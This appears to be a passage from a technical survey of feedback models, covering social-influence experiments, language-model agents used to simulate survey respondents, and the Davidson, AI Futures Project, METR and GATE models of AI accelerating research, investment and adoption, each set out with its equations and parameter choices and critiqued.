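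Some of these differences would arise without any social influence, because each world had different people. To measure this chance variation, the researchers randomly split the independent group into two halves of about 700, compared the songs' shares in the two halves, and repeated this 1,000 times. In both experiments, the worlds differed from one another significantly more than the halves did. The songs, the starting point and the kind of participant were the same, so the extra differences must have come from seeing other people's choices.

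In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a list with the most downloaded at the top, and the share of participants who listened to the leading song rose from about 20 percent to almost 50 percent. Unpredictability rose by about half, although Salganik and Watts (2009) note in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* that this increase narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Success also became more unequal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs are equally popular and approaches 1 if one song gets every download, ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the worlds of the first experiment and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the second.

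The songs' appeal still mattered. Those that did best in the independent group rarely did badly in any world, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. When Salganik and Watts repeated the second experiment with 2,930 older and more international participants, social influence again made success less predictable, but the effect was smaller. They suspect this was because these participants each listened to twice as many songs, so good songs were less likely to go unnoticed. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, the experimenters showed the songs' popularity in reverse order, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time.

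Random assignment makes this strong evidence that social influence can send identical markets in different directions. It is weaker evidence for Granovetter's model, because nobody measured the participants' thresholds. Downloading a free song is also a much smaller decision than buying software for a firm. A firm has more reason to investigate for itself, but it may find it safer to copy its competitors. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real cultural markets, where advertising and reviews add to it.

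The historical adoption curve of a technology is like the result from one of the eight worlds. A modeller who tunes an agent-based model until its average run matches that curve may be fitting the model to an unusual course of events.

### Language models as agents

In the models described so far, a modeller wrote the agents' decision rule. Researchers can now describe a person in words and ask a language model what that person would do. *Generative Agents* (2023) used this method for the inhabitants of the simulated town of Smallville, who stored memories and drew on them when answering questions. In its evaluation, 100 people compared how believable the agents' answers were, but this did not test whether any real person would have answered that way. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) lists later uses of the method, including simulations of vaccine hesitancy, economic activity and a universal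 basic income in a society of more than 10,000 agents.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, compared such agents with the people they represented. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and the same people then filled in surveys and took part in experiments. To build an agent, the researchers put a person's transcript, survey answers or both into the prompt and told the language model to imitate that person. They left out the answers it had to predict. In a version revised in 2026, they used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with these results on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey:

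| Method | Answers matching the person's own |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Always choosing the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Agent with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Agent with the interview | 69.4% |
| Agent with interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

An earlier version of the work reported that agents matched people's answers 85 percent as accurately as people matched their own answers when asked again, and other papers still quote this figure. By that measure, the best agent in the table now scores 92 percent. But always choosing the most common answer would score 75 percent, so these percentages are less impressive than they sound. The best agent closes about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's consistency with their own answers.

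The interviews did not improve predictions of decisions about money. In five economic games with real payments, the choices of agents given interviews and surveys differed from people's choices by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents given only demographic facts were off by 0.27, and predicting the average choice would have been off by 0.28. When people repeated the games, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. A model of investment or adoption depends more on choices like these than on opinions about religion or family.

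Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, reached a more negative conclusion. They gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, then put new questions to both the person and this "digital twin". Across 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged only 0.20. Twins were barely closer to people's answers than agents given only demographic facts. The twins' average answer to a question also differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error expected when estimating that average from ten people.

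Some of the errors went in a consistent direction. Twins accepted algorithms in hiring more readily than the people they represented, which would be a serious bias in a simulation of AI adoption. They also tended to answer factual questions correctly when people got them wrong. In a well-known experiment on default options, the twins reproduced the human tendency to stay with the default, but in a new experiment they did not. Peng and colleagues think the twins probably succeeded in the first experiment because the training data included descriptions of it.

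The two teams used different language models, but the difference in their questions probably matters more. Park and colleagues mostly asked about subjects close to those in the interviews. They estimate that the answer appears in the transcripts for about one survey question in ten and can be inferred from them for about four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked how people would react to unfamiliar situations, which is closer to what a simulation of the future needs. They ran most of their tests on GPT-4.1, but newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall.

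In both studies, the agents varied less than real people. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In Park and colleagues' survey, the standard deviation was 70 percent of the human figure for agents given only demographic facts and 87 percent for those given interviews and surveys. Too little variation could reverse the result of a threshold model. Suppose real firms' thresholds have an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 13, so that nearly all of them adopt. If the agents had the same average but a standard deviation of 11.3, which is 87 percent of 13, adoption would stop at about two firms. The 87 percent figure comes from survey answers and may not carry over to firms' thresholds, but the example shows that agents can look realistic in a survey and still produce the wrong total.

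Agents may also react too strongly. Park and colleagues repeated five published experiments with both people and agents, and the typical effect among the best-informed agents was 4.9 times as large as among people, partly because the agents' answers varied too little. An exaggerated reaction makes a feedback loop too strong, and the error grows with each round.

Researchers have tried two ways to reduce such errors. One is to train the language model further on human answers. Park and colleagues did this with a smaller model, which matched 75.2 percent of the survey answers and removed more of the distortions, but predicted the same choice for nearly everyone in the economic games. The other is to limit the language model's role. For travel choices, *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) keeps a conventional model and uses the language model to adjust it. On opinion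 surveys, its method correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups in 84.3 percent of 400 comparisons, all from survey families included in its training data. Simulating feedback also requires the size of those differences.

A modeller who uses a commercial language model also loses some control over the decision rule. Park and colleagues found that when both models had only demographic facts, Claude Opus 5.5 showed a lack of variety, while the older GPT-4o showed little of this problem. Replacing the language model can therefore change the simulated population, and a saved seed can't reproduce earlier results once a company withdraws the old version.

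Park's and Peng's teams both questioned their agents one at a time. In a simulation of feedback, the agents must also influence one another about as strongly as people do. Because they all run on the same language model, their errors are likely to be in the same direction and add up. Researchers could test how strongly the agents influence one another by putting them in a music market with eight worlds and comparing the inequality and unpredictability with the human results. They would need new songs and a new design, because the original experiment is probably in the training data.

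## Models of AI speeding up AI research

Models of AI research usually track aggregates, such as the efficiency of AI software, the supply of computing power and the share of research tasks AI can perform, rather than individual people. The equation dA/dt = k·A^r describes the case where AI already does all the research. Three published models start earlier, when people still do most of it. Each needs a rule for how fast AI takes over tasks and another for how much that speeds up research.

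All three rely on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A new training method that gets the same result with half the computing power doubles the effective compute of existing chips.

### Davidson's model of 2023

Tom Davidson wanted to know how quickly AI could go from performing a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks to performing all of them. His model, which the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy published in 2023, weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. A task counts once companies could profitably hand it to AI within a year of making that a priority, even if none has done so. The central variable is the effective compute of the largest training run:

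effective compute = software × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

Software here means the efficiency of the algorithms. Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add.

Research raises the first two factors. Davidson estimated from past data that each doubling of cumulative research spending produces roughly 1.25 doublings of software efficiency and five doublings of computing power per dollar. The third factor depends on investors, who he assumes will recognize AI's value once it can automate about 6 percent of tasks. The share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run then triples every year until it reaches a cap.

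To convert effective compute into tasks, Davidson had to guess how much more compute AI needs to perform 100 percent of tasks than to perform 20 percent. His best guess is 10,000 times as much, but he considered anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. One argument starts from the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose training runs differed in size by a factor of about 300. If going from 20 to 100 percent takes two more improvements of that size, the factor is about 90,000. Another argument, based on a comparison of the brain sizes and abilities of humans and animals, suggests a factor of only about 100. Davidson calls the evidence weak, and the length of the whole transition depends heavily on this number.

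As AI takes over tasks, people move to the ones that remain. If AI performs a share x of research tasks, each remaining task gets 1/(1 − x) times as much human labour, so research speeds up by at least that factor. If AI also does far more work on its own tasks than people ever did, the gain can be as large as

1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

The parameter ρ is negative, and the closer it is to zero, the more easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. Davidson's best guess of −0.5 makes the exponent 3, so automating half the tasks speeds up research by a factor of two to eight.

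At each time step, the computer works out effective compute, looks up how many tasks AI can now do, and calculates how much faster research and the economy grow. Faster research improves software and chips, which raises effective compute again. A slower loop runs through the economy, where higher output leaves more money to spend on training.

| Calculation | Years from 20 to 100 percent of tasks |
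|---|---|
| Rough estimate without automation | 8 |
| Full model with human investment only | 12 |
| Full model with automation | 5 |
| Median of the Monte Carlo simulation | 2.9 |

Automation shortens the transition from twelve years to five. The last row comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model many times with parameters drawn at random from stated ranges. Its median is lower than the best-guess result partly because the random draws sometimes make full automation easy to reach, which rules out a large gap. In some runs, research is also much easier to automate than other work, so it is already going quickly when the transition begins. The middle 80 percent of results range from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

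Davidson then adjusted these results using his own judgment. He thought the model left out possible sudden jumps in capability and the delays in training and deploying AI. He kept his median at about three years but widened his middle 80 percent range to between 0.3 and 20 years.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, released a more detailed model in December 2025. It covers only research on AI software, but it splits that research into two skills. One is coding. The other is research taste, the skill of choosing promising experiments and learning from their results. A simplified version has four equations:

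- E = C·S
- X = [w·K^ρ + (1 − w)·H^ρ]^(1/ρ)
- research effort = T·X
- dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort

E is effective compute, C is the computing power used for training, and S is software efficiency. X is the rate at which the company completes experiments. It depends on K, the computing power available for experiments, and H, the combined coding labour of people and AI, both reduced to account for diminishing returns. The weight w sets their relative influence. T is research taste, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, as in Jones's equation. In the model, as E rises, AI can do a larger share of the coding and its research taste improves, which closes the feedback loops.

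The coding loop dominates at first. Better AI writes more of the code, so the company runs more experiments and uses the results to improve the AI. This stage ends when the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding, a milestone the modellers call an Automated Coder.

By then the coding loop is weakening, because the company has plenty of code but too little computing power to run it. The modellers' median for ρ is about −0.15. If coding labour and computing power had equal weight, ten times as much coding labour would give 2.9 times as many experiments, but even unlimited coding labour would give fewer than 90 times as many. The modellers are very unsure about this limit. Their 90 percent range for how much unlimited coding labour could speed up progress is 2 to 201 times.

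The research taste loop then becomes more important. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so it helps even when the company can't run more experiments. AI first replaces the researchers with the weakest judgement, then better ones, until it matches the best human researcher. This milestone is called the Superhuman AI Researcher, and once AI reaches it, the company no longer needs human researchers.

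In the last stage, AI improves its own research taste without human help. If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. With the median parameters that Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, chose in December 2025, each doubling driven by taste alone took 20 percent longer than the last. The doublings got shorter in 38 percent of his simulations. Many of the other simulations still reached superintelligence within several years because computing power kept growing.

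### Data and judgement in the parameters

The December version uses time horizons to estimate how much effective compute full coding automation needs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a time horizon as the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. METR has measured many time horizons, so the past trend is based on data, but no measurement shows what horizon an AI system would need to replace a company's programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wondered whether a horizon of a month would be enough or whether it would have to be a hundred years.

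Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two other ways to locate this point. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, uses the speed-up that AI gives software engineers. They also published a three-parameter calculation, which assumes that the speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially and gives similar dates.

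Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 at full coding automation. The speed-up's excess over 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026. Coding would then be fully automated around May 2028.

| Quantity | Evidence | Where judgement comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Present coding speed-up | A METR experiment found 1.04 to 1.2 times; engineers at Anthropic reported 4 times | How far to discount each source |
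| Speed-up at full coding automation | None yet | 20 in Kokotajlo's short calculation, 32 in the full model's median case |
| Value of a top researcher's experiments relative to a median researcher's | A survey with 12 answers and tests by P-Zero Research | A factor of about 4 |
| How fast AI's research taste improves | The pace at which AI passed through the human range on other skills | Whether research taste will follow the same pattern |
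| Future computing power and staff | Past growth | When growth will slow, and by how much |

The AI Futures Project was encouraged that estimates based on time horizons, revenue and coding speed-ups all gave similar dates. The three estimates use different data, and Kokotajlo described them as independent, but the same few people chose the parameters for all three. Each set of parameters also includes a guess about what full coding automation looks like. The modellers admit that they may have favoured their existing views without noticing, and Lifland had seen results from the three-parameter calculation before he set his values for the speed-up. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be.

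The August version also changed the feedback loop so that software improvements take effect only after a training run has used them. This adds a generation time and makes the fastest transitions less likely.

### Adjusting the output by hand

The modellers adjust their simulation results using their own judgement. In December 2025, Lifland's simulations gave a median of late 2030 for full coding automation, but he moved it to mid-2032 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found and thought a shortage of training data might slow progress. His previous model had given late 2028 when he himself estimated 2030, and he now thinks his own estimate was closer. Kokotajlo pushed his dates back by a year.

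Both then shortened their estimates of the time from full coding automation to superintelligence, because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Lifland raised the probability that the transition takes less than three years from 43 to 60 percent.

Brendan Halstead, who joined them for the August update, made his adjustments more mechanically. He cut the model's 70 percent chance of full coding automation by January 2030 to 60 percent because it seemed overconfident. The next stage ends with AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything. In a quarter of his simulations, he made this stage last at least six months, in case real research contains slow steps that the equations omit. In some runs, he also capped it at two, five or ten years, chosen at random, to allow for faster chip production.

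Such adjustments are reasonable if the modeller knows that something is missing from the model and roughly which way it would push the result. But readers should treat the published median as the modeller's own forecast, informed by the model. The modellers show the figures before and after the adjustment, so a critic can accept the equations and still reject the adjustment.

### The update of November 2026

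The forecasts have changed several times. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029.

On 5 November, METR published a report estimating that research at Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in earlier years, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 percent chance of an effect that large by November.

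Five days after METR's report, the modelers published new forecasts. All of them now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. To update the model's date, they kept its equations and parameter ranges but used only the runs that matched the 1.7-fold effect. The median date in those runs is February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold effect in May 2026 gives a later date, because it selects runs in which AI's influence grew less steeply than in most of those that matched the 1.7-fold effect alone.

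They also used simpler methods:

| Method | Date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, only runs matching the 1.7-fold effect | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Growth in engineers' self-reported speed-up | Mid-2028 |

Selecting runs in this way works if the equations are right and only the parameter guesses were off. If the equations are wrong, the selected runs are those in which unusual parameter values happened to offset the error, and there is little reason to trust their later results. The model gave the observed result less than a 4 percent chance, which is some evidence that the equations are wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for an error but reached no strong conclusion, so the specific date of February 2027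 seems less reliable than the broader claim that their dates should be earlier.

The new evidence is also hard to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and that the company removed the most important data, which it considered proprietary, from the published version. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

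Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, broadly accepts METR's findings but objects to a later link in the model. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. In their model, further AI research leads to this result. Tadepalli points out that progress may instead depend on things outside AI research, such as collecting data in other fields, and METR's report contains no evidence about that. He also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of Anthropic's acceleration. In the model, that would be a larger exogenous input rather than a stronger loop. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI handles much shorter tasks in companies' real work than such forecasts suggest.

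### METR's small model

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, found the AI Futures Model hard to follow and spent about 15 hours building a smaller one. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, from February 2026, has two equations:

S′(t) = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f(t) = σ(v·(log(C·S) − log E_hac))

The first gives the speed at which software improves, and the second gives the share of research tasks that AI can do.

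- S is the efficiency of AI software, and S′ is its rate of change.
- L is human research labour and C is computing power. Both are exogenous inputs that change over time.
- f is the share of research tasks that AI can perform. People work only on the rest, so each remaining task gets L/(1 − f) of their labour.
- α and ζ are the elasticities of research output with respect to labour and computing power.
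- β measures how quickly software gets harder to improve.
- C·S is effective compute, and E_hac is the level at which AI can do half the tasks.
- v is the speed of automation. Effective compute has to grow by a factor of e^(1/v) to take AI from 50 to 73 percent of tasks.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1.

The loop runs from S to f and back. Better software lets AI do more tasks, people concentrate on fewer, and software improves faster.

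Kwa drew most of his ranges from other models and from asking colleagues. To take one step, we can pick α = 0.2, ζ = 0.7, β = 0.6 and 1/v = 2.5 from within those ranges, with AI able to do a third of the tasks in January 2026. We measure S, C and L relative to that month, so all three start at 1. With these values, AI can do half the tasks once effective compute is 5.7 times as large. In Kwa's model, software efficiency initially grows fivefold a year, a continuous rate of log 5 = 1.61, so we scale the first equation to match.

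With a time step of one month, S rises by 1.61/12 = 0.134. In Kwa's inputs, human labour doubles and computing power grows by a factor of 2.6 every year, which gives the monthly increases below.

| | January 2026 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency, S | 1 | 1.134 |
| Computing power, C | 1 | 1.083 |
| Human labour, L | 1 | 1.059 |
| Share of tasks AI can do, f | 33.3% | 35.2% |
| Research output, relative to January | 1 | 1.076 |
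| Growth rate of S, per year | 1.609 | 1.605 |

Research output rises 7.6 percent in the month, but software has also become about 7.8 percent harder to improve, so its growth rate falls very slightly. Computing power raises output by 5.7 percent, extra staff by 1.2 percent and automation by only 0.6 percent.

If we continue the calculation in very short steps, AI can do 58 percent of the tasks in January 2027, 79 percent a year later and 91 percent in January 2029. Kwa assumes that growth in staff and computing power slows from about then. If the slowdown begins that month, AI reaches 99 percent in late 2031. The last eight percentage points take almost as long as the first 58 because, under the logistic rule, multiplying effective compute by a given factor removes only a fixed fraction of the remaining work.

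We can measure the loop's contribution by holding f at a third in the first equation and letting it change only in the second. AI then reaches 99 percent in mid-2032, only about eight months later than with the loop. With these values, most of the progress comes from the growth of computing power, which the model takes as an input. A larger α would make the loop matter more, but no values in Kwa's ranges reach the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

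Across all the simulations in METR's note, the median date of 99 percent automation is in 2032, given as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another. In most runs, by 2035 software has become between a thousand and ten million times as efficient, and research output has risen 300 to 3,000 times. Kwa puts little weight on the exact date because he spent little time on the parameters.

### Detail against simplicity

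The AI Futures Model had 33 parameters when Kwa compared the two, and his has 8. They also disagree about how far AI can replace people and about what happens when one input runs short:

| | Davidson | AI Futures Model | METR's small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI do every research task? | Yes, at a set level of effective compute | Yes | No, it only gets closer |
| Largest gain in labour from automating half the tasks | 8 times | 2.8 times (coding only) | 2 times |
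| Can computing power replace labour? | Up to a limit | Up to a limit | Without limit |
| Does economic growth pay for more AI? | Yes | No | No |

The second row applies Davidson's formula to all three. The AI Futures Model sets ρ at −2 for coding tasks, and Kwa allows no substitution between tasks, which makes the exponent 1. The differences grow as AI does more of the tasks. At 90 percent, the largest gains are 1,000, 32 and 10 times. Changing ρ may therefore affect the result more than adding several new variables.

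Modelling full automation requires a similar choice. In the AI Futures Model, the curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do levels off at 105 percent, so it crosses 100 percent at a definite date. Kwa finds 105 somewhat arbitrary. The modellers reply that if the curve levelled off at exactly 100, people would always do some important coding task better than AI, which the modellers consider unrealistic. Both positions are defensible, but under Kwa's rule his model can never give a date for full automation, so he reports the date of 99 percent automation instead.

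Kwa chose most of his assumptions to slow modelled progress, but not his Cobb-Douglas rule for combining labour and computing power. Under that rule, unlimited computing power would bring unlimited progress even with a fixed staff, which Lifland considers implausible. Kwa answers that the ratio of computing power to labour changes only by a factor of 10 to 100 in the period that matters. His defence is good near the lower figure. With equal weights and the AI Futures Model's ρ of about −0.15, ten times as much computing power raises output by a factor of 2.9, compared with 3.2 under Cobb-Douglas. A hundred times as much raises it by a factor of 6.7, compared with 10 under Cobb-Douglas.

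Kwa mainly argues that a larger model is harder to understand, easier to fit to noise in the data, and more sensitive to its assumptions. In the December version, changing one parameter for the shape of the time-horizon trend could move the forecast for full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. The August update supports his argument because the modellers moved most of the weight away from time horizons, and their three-parameter calculation gave similar dates to the full model.

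Detail is easier to justify when modelling what happens after coding is automated. Kwa's model doesn't include research taste as a separate variable, so it can't represent the loop that drives the later stages of the AI Futures Model, and he says it should not be used for them. The AI Futures Model also simulates training runs separately, so its users can explore what would happen if a government limited the computing power available for AI development. A curve fitted to past speed-ups can't be used for this. But the parameters for the later stages have the least data behind them. The extra equations make the modellers' assumptions easier to criticise without making the result more accurate.

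Neither approach predicted what METR reported in November. With values from the middle of Kwa's ranges, the small model predicts that AI would speed up software progress by a factor of about 1.2 by then. The factor exceeds 1.7 only if nearly every parameter is at the fast end of its range. Kwa also doubts that anyone can test his model on earlier years, since AI did very little of the research before 2025.

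The small model seems the better choice for a first estimate of when AI will do most research, because a reader can check every step. Its agreement with the larger model only modestly supports either one, because both take similar projections of computing power as inputs and Kwa built the small model by simplifying the larger one.

### What the models leave out

None of the three models treats data as a separate input. Davidson and Kwa leave it out, and the AI Futures Model implicitly assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. If AI companies run short of training tasks, or of people who can judge the answers, all three models will give dates that are too early.

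The models also omit political reactions. Since August, the AI Futures Project has stated that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically possible. Kwa says that, barring a deliberate slowdown, any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036. If a government restricted training after an accident, it would be responding to AI progress, so the restriction would form a balancing loop. In these models, however, the modeller can only impose such a restriction from outside.

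The largest omission is the response of the wider economy. The two newer models take computing power from a projection, so it grows at the same rate however much AI earns. The August version of the AI Futures Model does project revenue, but only to estimate how much effective compute full coding automation needs, and higher revenue doesn't lead to more chips. Davidson's model, although the oldest, goes further, because AI raises economic output and part of the extra output pays for training. But he estimated how fast investors would increase their spending instead of modeling their decisions. None of the three models includes the possibility that investors stop buying chips because AI has failed to earn back what they paid for earlier ones.

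## Models linking AI to investment, adoption and regulation

Computing power costs money, so its growth depends on what investors expect AI to earn. GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) therefore calculates investment itself instead of taking it from a projection. Epoch AI released the model in March 2025, with an interactive version that lets anyone change the parameters.

### How GATE turns investment into growth

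*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) describes a reinforcing loop that runs through the whole economy. Investment pays for chips and research, which raise effective compute. More effective compute allows AI to perform more of the economy's tasks and companies to run more copies of it, which the paper calls digital workers. The extra work raises output, and part of that output funds further investment.

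Better software makes every installed chip more useful, whereas a better chip design helps only with new purchases. About 30 percent of computing hardware wears out or becomes obsolete each year. The share of tasks that AI can do follows a rule adapted from Davidson's model. Each tenfold increase in effective compute between a lower and an upper level adds the same number of percentage points to this share, which reaches 100 percent at the upper level.

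Output depends on capital and on effective labour, which combines the work that people and AI do:

- effective labour = (average of w^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)
- output = A × (effective labour)^0.65 × (capital)^0.35

Here w is the amount of work done on a task and A is a constant. The default value of ρ is −0.65. It is negative, as in Davidson's model, so tasks are complements. For example, an airline with unlimited ticket agents still needs pilots.

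We can work out how tight this limit is. Suppose AI supplies unlimited work on the tasks it can do, while capital stays the same. Output can then rise at most by these factors:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Displaced workers move to other tasks | Displaced workers stop working |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 45 | 10 |

Erdil and colleagues took ρ from studies that put the economy's elasticity of substitution between 0.45 and 0.87, converting both ends of the range to values of ρ and averaging them. (The average is actually closer to −0.69.) But those studies measured how easily capital and labour replace each other, not how easily one task replaces another. The range is also wide. With 30 percent of tasks automated, the low end limits effective labour to 1.9 times its starting level, and the high end to 15.5 times.

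Adjustment costs slow the loop. Chip factories take years to build and need specialised equipment, so GATE makes computing hardware more expensive when buyers want a lot of it quickly. With the default settings, each chip costs 1.3 times the normal price if the world's stock grows by 10 percent in a year, and ten times the normal price if the stock doubles. Ordinary capital, such as buildings and vehicles, also costs more to expand quickly, but the increase is much smaller.

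### An investor who plans the whole future

An imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions in GATE. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, chip research and software research, and divides computing power between training AI and running it. Because each set of shares must add up to 100 percent, the planner has five numbers to choose per year. The planner tries to maximize total human welfare, giving less weight to later years and to an extra dollar when people are richer.

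As in other models with planners, the computer has to search for the whole path at once. It starts with a guess for all 800 numbers over 160 years, calculates the resulting welfare, and changes the numbers slightly in the direction that raises welfare. It repeats this until the improvements are negligible. The result is the first 80 years of the final path.

A forward simulation with fixed behavioural rules would treat investors very differently from GATE. Suppose AI companies always reinvest half of last year's revenue. If they earned $100 billion last year, they invest $50 billion this year, regardless of what AI might earn in 2035. If the government announced a tax on AI profits starting in five years, GATE's planner would change its investment plans immediately, while these companies would not respond until the tax reduced their revenue.

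Planning ahead is also why GATE's investment figures are so large. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, note that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, much of which AI could capture by doing their jobs. If full automation is ten years away and worth $50 trillion a year, achieving it a year sooner is worth about $31 trillion today at a 5 percent discount rate. The true figure is lower because people in such a rich future would value extra income less. A planner who is certain of this payoff will spend trillions before AI earns anything.

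Real investors probably fall somewhere between the planner and the rule of thumb. They anticipate future profits but disagree about them, and a company that speeds up automation for everybody collects only part of the benefit. A modeller can estimate a rule of thumb from past investment, but it is much harder to find out how closely investors resemble a planner who knows exactly how much computing power full automation will take.

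### Growth of 23 percent and investment of $25 trillion

With the default settings, world output grows by more than 20 percent a year by the time AI can do 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year, which economists often call explosive, requires AI to do roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho had expected complementarity between tasks to slow growth more than it did.

The table of limits helps explain this result. If automating 30 percent of tasks raises output by the maximum of 80 percent within three years, output grows by about 22 percent a year. High growth at this stage depends on how quickly the gain arrives, and it can't continue unless AI takes over more tasks or capital expands.

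The default run also gives growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call far too aggressive to be plausible. The run's optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the article that announced the model, gave a slightly lower figure of 20 percent and also called it unrealistic. GATE's starting data put actual spending on AI computing at about $200 billion a year, less than a hundredth of the $25 trillion optimum.

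The modellers built three optional frictions to make the results less extreme:

- *Research spillovers.* Companies receive only part of the benefit of their research, so the planner underestimates its value and does less of it.
- *Investor uncertainty.* In the test run, the planner sees a 50 percent chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30 percent of tasks.
- *No change of occupation.* People whose tasks AI takes over stop working instead of moving to other tasks.

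With all three switched on, growth is 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as in the peak years of East Asia's economic boom. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation. The spillover friction alone barely changes investment in 2025, but adding investor uncertainty reduces it from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, still far more than actual investment.

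The spillover friction may be weak because it applies to research funding rather than to the resulting progress. In the test run, the planner expects research to progress as if it had a tenth of the funding. But GATE assumes steeply diminishing returns, with an exponent of 0.14, so a tenth of the funding still produces 72 percent of the progress. Dividing the expected progress itself by ten would be a much harsher test.

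Potlogea and Ho conclude that the world may be investing too little in AI, though they add that harm from AI development counts against investing more. They say they don't know why the model's figure is so far from actual investment. The gap seems to be stronger evidence that the model is missing something important than that investors are wrong by a factor of a hundred.

### Outside reviews and optimisation errors

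Before release, Epoch AI asked outsiders to review the model. One reviewer praised its separate treatment of software and hardware and recommended publication, but questioned keeping ρ constant, because AI that handles routine work may make experienced staff more valuable, while more capable AI could supervise or replace them. The reviewer also pointed out that AI research can harm people outside the company, for example if somebody loses control of weapons or biohazards, or if politics becomes unstable. The model's spillover friction includes only the benefits that companies ignore, not these harms, so it always implies that companies do too little research.

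Other critics disagree about whether GATE overstates or understates growth. Sceptics of rapid growth object that it leaves out the slow spread of technology, the robots needed for manual tasks, and the market power of AI companies. Some AI researchers consider it too conservative, because AI in the model doesn't improve technology outside AI, and software can't improve explosively unless the whole economy grows explosively too. Potlogea and Ho treat criticism from both sides as a reason for moderate confidence. But the errors may not cancel out, and nobody will know how large they are until someone adds the missing parts and reruns the model.

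The search for the best plan can also fail. In its guide to the interactive version, Epoch AI warns that optimisation errors make results unreliable for some parameter values. The computer may stop at a plan that no small change can improve, although a very different plan would be better. Users can check a surprising result by changing the parameters slightly and seeing whether the result changes a lot. This resembles halving the time step in a forward simulation, but it is a weaker test because both searches can stop at the same bad plan. In a note still in the technical paper, an editor asks whether anything prevents this.

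### The Bass equation and slow adoption

In GATE, digital workers can start on a task as soon as AI is able to do it and there is enough computing power to run them. In reality, firms have to hear about a new tool, test it and change how they work. The marketing scholar Frank Bass published the standard equation for this process in 1969:

da/dt = (p + q·a)·(1 − a)

Here a is the share of eventual users who have adopted. The parameter p measures how readily people adopt on their own, for instance because of advertising, and q measures how strongly existing users attract new ones. In the trade association's model, firms adopted only by copying others, so no firm could be the first. Including p solves this problem by letting some firms adopt without copying.

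With p = 0.01 and q = 0.5, firms start adopting at a rate of 1 percent of the market a year. When half have adopted, the rate is (0.01 + 0.25) × 0.5, or 13 percent a year. After that the rate falls, because fewer firms are left to adopt.

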